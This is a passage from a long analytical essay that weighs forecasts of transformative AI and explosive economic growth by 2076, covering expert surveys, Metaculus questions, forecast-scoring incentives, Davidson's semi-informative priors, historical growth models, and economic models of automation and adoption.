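The most recent results, from a tenth wave in June and July 2026, suggest a more gradual change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more. At 5% a year, output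 doubles in about 14 years, instead of 35 at 2%. Sustained growth at that rate would change the world a great deal within a lifetime, but it is far below the 30% a year that economists call explosive growth.

The experts expected large benefits from rapid AI progress. They forecast that annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall to 500,000 by 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress was slow. They expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than with slow progress. But they expected average life satisfaction worldwide to change little. It was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed it much, and some expected the gains from AI to go to a few people.

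Experts also expect more danger if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. The 10% is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but those earlier forecasts were not conditional on the speed of progress.

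### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register forecasts, and its community median gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. It has had two main questions about AGI since 2020. The easier one asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system must pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation, hard enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest
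- at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- a mathematics score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, that beats three quarters of candidates, working from images of the pages
- exploring every room of the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question, which omits the word "weakly", requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert interrogators who may send text, images and audio. The system must average 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

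A public demonstration would resolve either question, as would a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass. Neither question requires any effect on jobs, science or growth. The easier one could stay open for reasons unrelated to intelligence, because the Loebner Prize no longer runs and AI companies have little commercial reason to test their best model on a 1984 video game. The harder one is stricter than LEAP's definition in one respect, because it requires a robot, but a system could pass every part of it and still be unable to do most office jobs.

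In 2020 the Metaculus community's median date for the harder question was about fifty years away. It moved much closer in 2022. In spring of that year, the date for the easier question moved more than a decade earlier within weeks, after several companies announced more capable systems. By early 2025 the median for the harder question was about five years away, but it then moved later, to around 2033 by the end of the year. A median in the early 2030s implies a probability well above 50% by 2076, so Metaculus forecasters support the claim about dates more strongly than the LEAP experts do. But the median moved about four decades earlier in five years, so it cannot have been reliable throughout, and it could shift a long way again.

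Metaculus forecasters are volunteers, and those who answer questions about AGI may be unusually interested in it. This self-selection need not make forecasts on ordinary questions much less accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, so the study contains no evidence about forecasts made fifty years in advance.

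### Scoring over decades

Forecasting projects score people with rules under which honesty pays best. A common one, the Brier score, charges a penalty of *(q − x)²*, where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose true belief is *p* expects this penalty:

*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²*

The first term on the right is the same whatever the person says, and the second is zero when *q* equals *p*. So the best answer is the honest one, however far away the event is. But the expected loss from a careless answer matters less to the forecaster the later it is collected. Suppose the penalty is in units of $1,000, and a forecaster who would believe 60% after careful thought gives a hasty 40%. The expected loss is 0.2² × $1,000, or $40. If the organisers collect it in fifty years, and the forecaster discounts future money at 5%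 a year, the loss is worth about $3.50 today, which few people would do weeks of research to avoid.

The incentive is even weaker for small probabilities. The two groups in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight on extinction from AI, at 0.38% and 3%. Under the same rule, someone who believed 3% but reported 0.38% would expect to lose about 70 cents, before discounting for the wait, and nobody could collect if the extinction happened.

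Questions that ask for a date can distort answers as well as weaken effort. A correct forecast of AGI in 2030 earns its points 40 years sooner than a correct forecast of AGI in 2070. Many platforms use a logarithmic score, which grows with the probability that a forecaster gave to the date on which the event occurred. A forecaster who believes *p(t)* and discounts future points at a rate *r* maximises their expected discounted score by reporting a distribution proportional to *p(t)e<sup>−rt</sup>*, which shifts weight towards early dates. At 5% a year, someone who thinks 2030 and 2070 equally likely should report 88% for 2030. There is no direct evidence that Metaculus users do this, and many care more about being right than about points. But the incentive favours earlier dates, and the error cannot be detected from the scores until decades later.

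Past accuracy is also little help in judging forecasts fifty years ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days ahead. Fifty years is about sixty times as long as 300 days. AI systems now rival superforecasters on questions that resolve soon, and one won a seasonal Metaculus competition in September 2026, but they have no long-range record either.

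One remedy is to find questions that resolve soon and should change people's minds about the distant question. The 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* spent much of their time looking for such questions. One of the best, which would resolve by 2030, was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the two groups.

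## Estimates from the frequency of past transformations

Many of the sceptics in those studies assumed that the world changes slowly. A forecaster can test that assumption by counting how often changes as large as the industrial revolution have occurred. The count gives a prior, which is a probability set before looking at AI in detail. Evidence about AI can then raise or lower it.

### Two transitions in 10,000 years

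The usual examples are the agricultural revolution and the industrial revolution, two transitions in roughly 10,000 years. Suppose that such transitions happen at random and at a steady rate. If *h* is the amount of history so far and *f* is the amount still to come before 2076, the chance of at least one more is:

*P = 1 − e<sup>−2f/h</sup>*

The result depends heavily on the unit in which history is measured.

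| Unit | History so far | Next fifty years | Chance of another transition by 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 10,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Years lived by people (1 = an average year from 1956 to 2020) | about 240 | 50 to 80 | 34% to 49% |
| Doublings of world output | about 16 | 2 | 22% |
| Total world output (1 = everything produced so far) | 1 | about 3 | over 99% |

Counting calendar years gives a year in 5000 BC the same weight as a year today, although far more people are now alive to invent things. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried weighting each year by world population. By his figures, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as 168 years at the average population of 1956–2020. Adding the seventy years since 1956 gives about 240, and the few million people alive before 5000 BC would add little. The next fifty years count as fifty if population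 returns to its 1956–2020 average, and as about eighty if it stays at today's level. Counting births instead of years lived would give a lower chance, because ancient lives were short, so early history contains more births for each year lived.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, estimates that world output grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output therefore doubled between fifteen and sixteen times, with one transition for about every eight doublings. If output doubles every 25 years from now on, it will double twice more by 2076.

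Using total output in the formula gives an absurd answer. If output keeps growing at the same rate, people will produce roughly three times as much between now and 2076 as in all of history so far, so the formula predicts six more transitions by then. But people have produced most of the world's output to date since 1950, without a third transition.

Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a true rate from one-eighth to more than three and a half times the observed rate. This uncertainty alone widens the calendar-year estimate to a range of 0.1% to 3.6%. Davidson adds that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case the count of two is too high.

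### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Counting past transitions does not account for people now trying to build AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His main estimate starts from that effort. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort people have put in and that nobody has succeeded.

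The oldest method for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *N* failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success. Treating each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting each month as an attempt raises the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the facts about AI are the same.

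He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-year chance, *p*, chosen from experience of other difficult projects. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). The chance of failing in all of the next *m* years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, in which almost everything cancels:

*(n + 1/p − 1) / (n + 1/p + m − 1)*

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within *m* years:

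*m / (n + 1/p + m − 1)*

If nothing yet meets Davidson's definition, the period from 1956 to 2026 counts as 70 years of failure. With *p* = 1/300, the chance of success in the next 50 years is then 50/(70 + 300 + 50 − 1), or about 12%. Other values of *p* give very different results.

| First-year chance, *p* | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 4.5% |
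| 1/300 | 1/370 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 23% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1/72 | 41% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI greatly lower a forecast that began very high but hardly change one that began low. So past failure alone cannot justify a tiny probability of AGI by 2076. Someone who gives a tiny probability must have expected, before anyone tried to build AGI, that it would take many centuries. With *p* = 1/1000, for example, the chance of success doesn't reach 50% until 999 years after the attempts begin.

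Davidson chose *p* by comparing AGI with four kinds of project or event:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he suggested 1/300, with 1/50 as an optimistic figure.
- **Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** Most of these will presumably not arrive within a decade, so he set an upper limit of 1/100.
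- **Past transformations of work and society.** Two events, weighted by the pace of technological progress, gave an upper limit of 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of the open ones each year.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, called the method "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to.

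The objection is correct that *p* is a judgement and that it largely determines the result. But *p* can also be read as an estimate of how long AGI should take, since a *p* of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years of starting. People have opinions about how long it should take, and the formula shows what date those opinions imply.

Changes to the model itself matter less. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. For *p* = 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring several breakthroughs makes early success less likely, which shifts probability to later decades.

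### Counting research and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial. The first was a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had done. Based on the number of published papers, he assumed that this total was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research generally. The second was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single system. He measured this from the amount $1 would buy in 1956 to the amount that between $100 million and $100 billion would buy in 2036.

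These are his estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, ignoring failures before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimates rise because both inputs were growing quickly, so many of the trials fall in the years before 2036. The last column starts the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. If AGI could not have been built before then, the earlier failures are not evidence that it is difficult.

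Davidson also tried starting the count of years in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. With *p* = 1/300 and every year counted equally, the probability by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 0.22%. If he weights years by population instead, it falls only to 2.9%.

Davidson's final estimate combines the three kinds of trial and includes a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. It puts the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Karnofsky quotes 13% by 2060 from the same work, and a straight line between 2060 and 2100 implies about 16% by 2076. Davidson's forecast assumes that AGI had not arrived by 2020. When he also assumed that it would not arrive by 2025, the 2036 figure fell to 4.6%. The same adjustment lowers the 2076 figure to about 13%.

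This is well below the LEAP experts' estimate of about 66% by 2076. But Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about what AI systems can do, and he presents the result as a starting point. A forecaster who thinks current systems are close to AGI should give a much higher probability.

### Growth modes and growth curves

Another method is to find a pattern in past economic growth and extend it. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson estimated world output over two million years and described it as a series of "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry.

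To join an old economy of size *x* to a new one of size *y*, Hanson used this expression for total output:

*(x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>*

When *a* is 1, the two economies add together. The switch between them is more abrupt at higher values and very gradual near 0. The best fit was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

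Each new growth mode doubled output more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another mode follows the same pattern, the economy would double every one to three weeks, compared with about two and a half years under explosive growth of 30% a year. To estimate when the change would come, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier mode had. His preferred version gave 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote. A simpler version that added four modes together gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. He concluded only that such a transition may come within the next century.

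The dates vary so much because Hanson had only a few earlier modes to compare. His preferred version also implied that growth would keep speeding up, towards a doubling of output every 6.3 years. He put the doubling time at about 15 years when he wrote, but by Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double after 2000.

Roodman fitted a smooth curve instead of separate modes. If *Y* is world output, the basic form of his model, before he adds random shocks, is:

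*dY/dt = sY<sup>1+B</sup>*

When *B* is 0, output grows at a constant percentage rate. When *B* is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and the solution is:

*Y = [sB(T − t)]<sup>−1/B</sup>*

Output goes to infinity as *t* approaches the year *T*. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman gives *B* as about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. At that value, output multiplies by about 3.5 each time the time left until *T* halves.

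With random shocks included, the median date of divergence is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that the model also gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median of 2047.

Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could accelerate sharply or collapse. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, simulated output shot up and then crashed. He considers AI the most plausible route to an acceleration. Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, but that figure assumes the equation has the right form, which is the most doubtful part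 of the model.

The curve also fits the last two centuries badly. When Roodman predicted output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 from earlier data, the true figures were all in the top tenth of his predictions. This supports Hanson's view that the industrial revolution was a break with the past. The four figures since 1990 were all unusually low compared with his predictions. A curve that diverges in 2047 with *B* at 0.55 implies growth of nearly 9% a year in 2026, but the world economy is growing by about 3%.

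A similar extrapolation has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated, apparently in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman points out that output growth has slowed less, and that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Whether this slowdown ends the same way depends partly on whether AI can replace population growth as a source of new ideas.

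The ancient data are too weak to settle whether economic growth accelerated in steps or along a smooth curve. Estimates of output before about 1800 are mostly derived from estimates of population. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. The population estimates are themselves uncertain. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled some of the most widely used ones, admitted half-jokingly that they had occasionally made numbers up.

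The many published series also provide little independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that several well-known ones mostly combine the same few datasets. Michael Kremer's series relies chiefly on McEvedy and Jones, and Hanson's data for the farming era come from the same source. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair. Growth has changed enormously before, but the record is not enough to date the next change to within a few decades.

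### The burden of proof

Some people object that claiming to live at an exceptional time requires exceptional evidence. Karnofsky quantifies this objection. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky gives the present century a 15% to 30% chance.

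He replies that this century is already unusual. Anyone who expects civilisation to last for billions of years should think that people today live very near its beginning, when lasting changes are more likely. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it cannot keep growing at the present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. Research on AI is less than a century old. He thinks it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next thousand centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it begins.

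Karnofsky concedes that this still leaves his estimate about a hundred times too high, though 15% to 30% is actually 150 to 300 times 0.1%. He relies on the evidence about AI to justify the difference.

His reply shows that the present century differs from most past centuries, but not that it differs from the next few. Science, computers and a large world economy will presumably still exist in 2200, so they make a transformation more likely in every coming century, not especially in the years before 2076. The youth of AI research is a better argument, because in Davidson's model the yearly chance of success is highest at the start and falls with each failure. The limit on economic growth is a weaker one, since growth could also end in a long slowdown.

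The objection is weaker against the claim about 2076 than against Karnofsky's claim about the most important century, because any number of transitions can be as large as the industrial revolution, but only one century can be the most important. Whether people today have more influence over the future than anyone else will is a separate question from both.

The evidence needed to support the fifty-year claim therefore depends on the prior. Someone who starts from the calendar-year figure of 1% needs evidence 99 times as likely if the event is coming by 2076 as if it isn't to reach 50%. Someone who starts from Davidson's 12% needs evidence only about seven times as likely. A positive result on a medical test that detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people is stronger evidence than that, since it is nine times as likely in someone who has the disease. But as Karnofsky acknowledges,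 people have often claimed that their own cause was hugely important, and most of them must have been wrong. A confident forecast is much weaker evidence than such a test if the forecaster would have made it whether or not the event was coming.

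## Economic theory and market prices

The long-run record shows that economic growth has sped up enormously before, but not whether AI would speed it up again. Growth theory describes how AI could. The theory is of little use for predicting when capable AI will arrive, so it is mostly relevant to the second premise of the longtermist argument, that the event will be as large as the industrial revolution.

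### Machines as workers and researchers

Companies can use their profits to buy more machines, but not to increase the number of working-age adults. As the number of machines grows, each new one has fewer workers to run it and adds less to output. Investment alone therefore cannot keep an economy growing for long.

AI that could do every job would remove this limit, because companies could buy workers as well as machines. In the simplest model of such an economy, output is proportional to capital:

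*Y = AK*

Here *Y* is yearly output, *K* is the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers, and *A* is what each unit of capital produces in a year. If people reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *δ* of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at *sA − δ* a year. With *s* at 30% and *δ* at 5%, the economy grows indefinitely, by 10% a year if *A* is 0.5 and by 25% a year if *A* is 1.

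Whether growth reaches the explosive rate of 30% therefore depends on how cheap AI workers are. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimate the price at which it would. In their version, which assumes no technological progress at all, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that does one person's work costs less than:

*s<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000*

When people save 20% of output, the limit is about $15,000. The hardware and electricity for an AI worker would cost roughly the same if it needed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain. If it needed ten times as many, the cost would be $150,000, far above the limit. But hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so even that AI worker would cost less than $10,000 after a decade. The calculation leaves out robots, which is a serious gap because much of the world's work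 is physical and an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

If AI can also do research, *A* rises too, and growth can accelerate instead of settling at a steady rate. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with two equations:

*Y = AK<sup>β</sup>*

*(1/A)(dA/dt) ∝ A<sup>−φ</sup>I<sup>λ</sup>*

The left side of the second equation is the growth rate of ideas, and *I* is spending on research. A higher *λ* means that extra spending speeds up research more, and a higher *φ* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. In the first equation, raising capital by 1% raises output by *β*%. Growth accelerates if:

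*λ/φ + β > 1*

To see why, suppose output doubles, and capital and research spending double with it. Technology eventually improves by a factor of 2<sup>λ/φ</sup>, and the extra capital multiplies output by 2<sup>β</sup>. If the two together more than double output, each round of reinvestment produces a larger proportional gain than the one before.

Erdil and Besiroglu take *λ/φ* to be about 0.32, from a study of American productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so *β* must exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If AI can do every job, *β* could be as high as 1, because twice as many factories, machines and AI workers should produce twice as much. Adding *λ/φ* would bring the total to 1.32, and doubling the inputs would then multiply output by about 2.5. Capital now receives about 42% of the income of American business. Using that figure for *β* gives a total of 0.74, which is consistent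 with growth not accelerating.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automating research could raise growth or, under some conditions, make output infinite in finite time. In the same model, a few essential tasks that are hard to automate can hold growth down, which is the main counterargument. Tom Davidson's 2021 report drew on this literature and tentatively gave a 30% probability of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100. Spreading that probability evenly over the years from 2023 gives roughly a third by 2076. These probabilities are the forecasters' own judgements, since the equations show only what would follow if AI could replace workers.

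### Epoch AI's simulation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a larger model that also simulates how AI gets built. In the model, investment pays for computing power and for research on chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how little automation the model needed to produce fast growth. With its standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated 50% to 70%. They then added three obstacles: investors are unsure how far automation can go, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

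The model is a poor guide to dates because its results for the first few years are so far from observed behaviour. Its standard settings gave growth of 23% in 2027 and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025 alone, fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho call the growth figure extremely unlikely, but they suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI.

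*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, lists some omissions that raise the model's growth forecasts and others that lower them. The model assumes no shortage of training data and doesn't distinguish mental from physical tasks, so in the model software can replace a plumber without a robot. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, and including that would make growth faster. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, called some of its cost assumptions controversial but thought that writing them down gave people something definite to argue about.

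### The tasks that machines can't speed up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and machines learn to do 90 of those hours' work instantly. If the other ten hours cannot be sped up, the project goes ten times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of the working time cannot be sped up, the project can go at most 1/*f* times as fast.

An economy is more flexible than a single project because people can change what they produce and how. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is near 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When *σ* is 1 or more, no task is essential, and infinite productivity at one task makes total output infinite.

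Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that *σ* is well below 1, so tasks are "weak links" and the scarcest ones limit total output. If machines become infinitely productive at everything except a share *f* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a gain 1/*f* times larger, because it lets the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. With *f* at 10%, the two formulas give these gains:

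| Elasticity of substitution, *σ* | Workers stay in their old tasks | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | none | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The tenfold limit for the 100-hour project matches the top right cell, where tasks combine in fixed proportions and people spend all their time on what machines can't do. Elsewhere in the table, with the same 10% of tasks left to people, the gain ranges from less than threefold to a hundredfold. Much of the dispute is about the value of *σ*, for which the evidence is indirect. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these are for substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while the standard setting in Epoch AI's model is equivalent to about 0.6.

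Bottlenecks limit how much output can rise before growth slows again, but even a tenfold rise would be enormous. If it happened within nine years, the economy would grow by about 30% a year over that period. Spread over fifty years, it would add 4.7% a year.

Jones and Tonetti's examples involve smaller shares of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so machines that were infinitely productive at making it would raise output by about 2% if *σ* were 0.5. With the same *σ*, machines that were infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%. At their preferred *σ* of 0.3, the increase would be less than 20%.

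They also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

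Jones and Tonetti expect an outcome between the two simulations, neither of which is a forecast. The fast one begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the real rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the economy starts to behave like the computer industry. The slow one depends on estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated. Jones and Tonetti got these by asking ChatGPT, and they admit that this measurement is "heroic". Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation lowers the minimum gap between machine and human productivity growth in American business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

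Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the argument but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Economic history can't easily settle this, because people remained better than machines at a large share of tasks in every past wave of automation, so there is no record of what happens when that share approaches zero.

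In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a more ambitious claim, that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than any human. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a bottleneck at one stage can hold back a whole research process, and that physical resources are limited. He also argues that large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. He concludes that the hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

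Erdil and Besiroglu's equations already allow for ideas getting harder to find, through *φ*, and growth can still accelerate. On resources, they calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that less than 2% of habitable land is built up. Output could therefore grow a hundredfold before land became scarce, even if each unit of output needed as much land as now. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years. These replies support explosive growth better than they support the claim Thorstad disputes, that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people, since an economy could grow tenfold without that happening. His complaint about evidence also partly applies to the growth models, which, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, go well beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

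Weak links could also cause the dangers of AI to arrive well before most of its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that most of the benefits will come only when machines can do nearly every task, whereas a criminal needs to damage only one link to do harm. An AI that excelled only at software would add little to output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

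### Estimates from current uses of AI

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much smaller number by looking only at what AI might do within ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of American tasks, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, and that automation would save 27% of the labour cost of each. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the affected work, so the total gain in productivity is:

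*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%*

This gain is for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same method to larger productivity gains, extrapolated from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and gets about 20% over a decade. This is higher than Acemoglu's estimate partly because of the larger gains and partly because the calculation drops his assumption that companies will automate only 23% of the tasks AI could do. With that assumption restored, the result is less than 5%.

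*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects more than a dozen estimates of AI's economic effects. Penn Wharton, a budget-modelling group, expects AI to raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and by only 3.7% by 2075. Goldman Sachs expected it to add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade once most businesses had adopted it. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that automating every task within twenty years would raise growth to about 18% a year and cut wages by about 85%.

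These estimates differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about what AI can do. Acemoglu and Penn Wharton estimate savings on existing tasks, and Penn Wharton explicitly leaves out new products. Neither considers machines that do most research, so their results don't contradict Korinek and Suh's. Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable challenge to claims about the next few years, but he did not design it to show what AI might do by 2076.

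In simulations by the research organisation RAND, growth was on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher when AI could fully replace workers than when it could only assist them. The median difference was 2.6 points. RAND treats this as an upper bound, since it assumes that the autonomous systems are safe and work as intended.

### How long adoption takes

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy. A better AI method has little effect until companies build useful products from it. Customers must then learn to use those products, organisations must change their procedures and staffing, and sometimes the law must change too. Laboratory progress doesn't speed up these later stages much, especially where mistakes can kill people.

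Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor call such technologies "normal", but they expect AI to matter as much as electricity did.

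The survey evidence so far mostly supports them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives themselves used it an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes.

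The same studies also contain some evidence against a slow path. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly and that the companies producing AI models already accounted for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. This is several times Acemoglu's figure, though people often overestimate how much new software will help them. Most of Carollo and colleagues' analysis dates from June 2026, so neither study can show the effect of the most recent systems.

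Past adoption may also be a poor guide if AI becomes able to do whole jobs. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a company might need few changes to take on an AI system that could work as a remote employee. Regulation could still keep such systems out, though Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that it would do so for long. They point out that Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and banned machinery exports during the industrial revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. But those bans were meant to keep technology from rivals, so their failure is weaker evidence about whether a country can limit a technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power.

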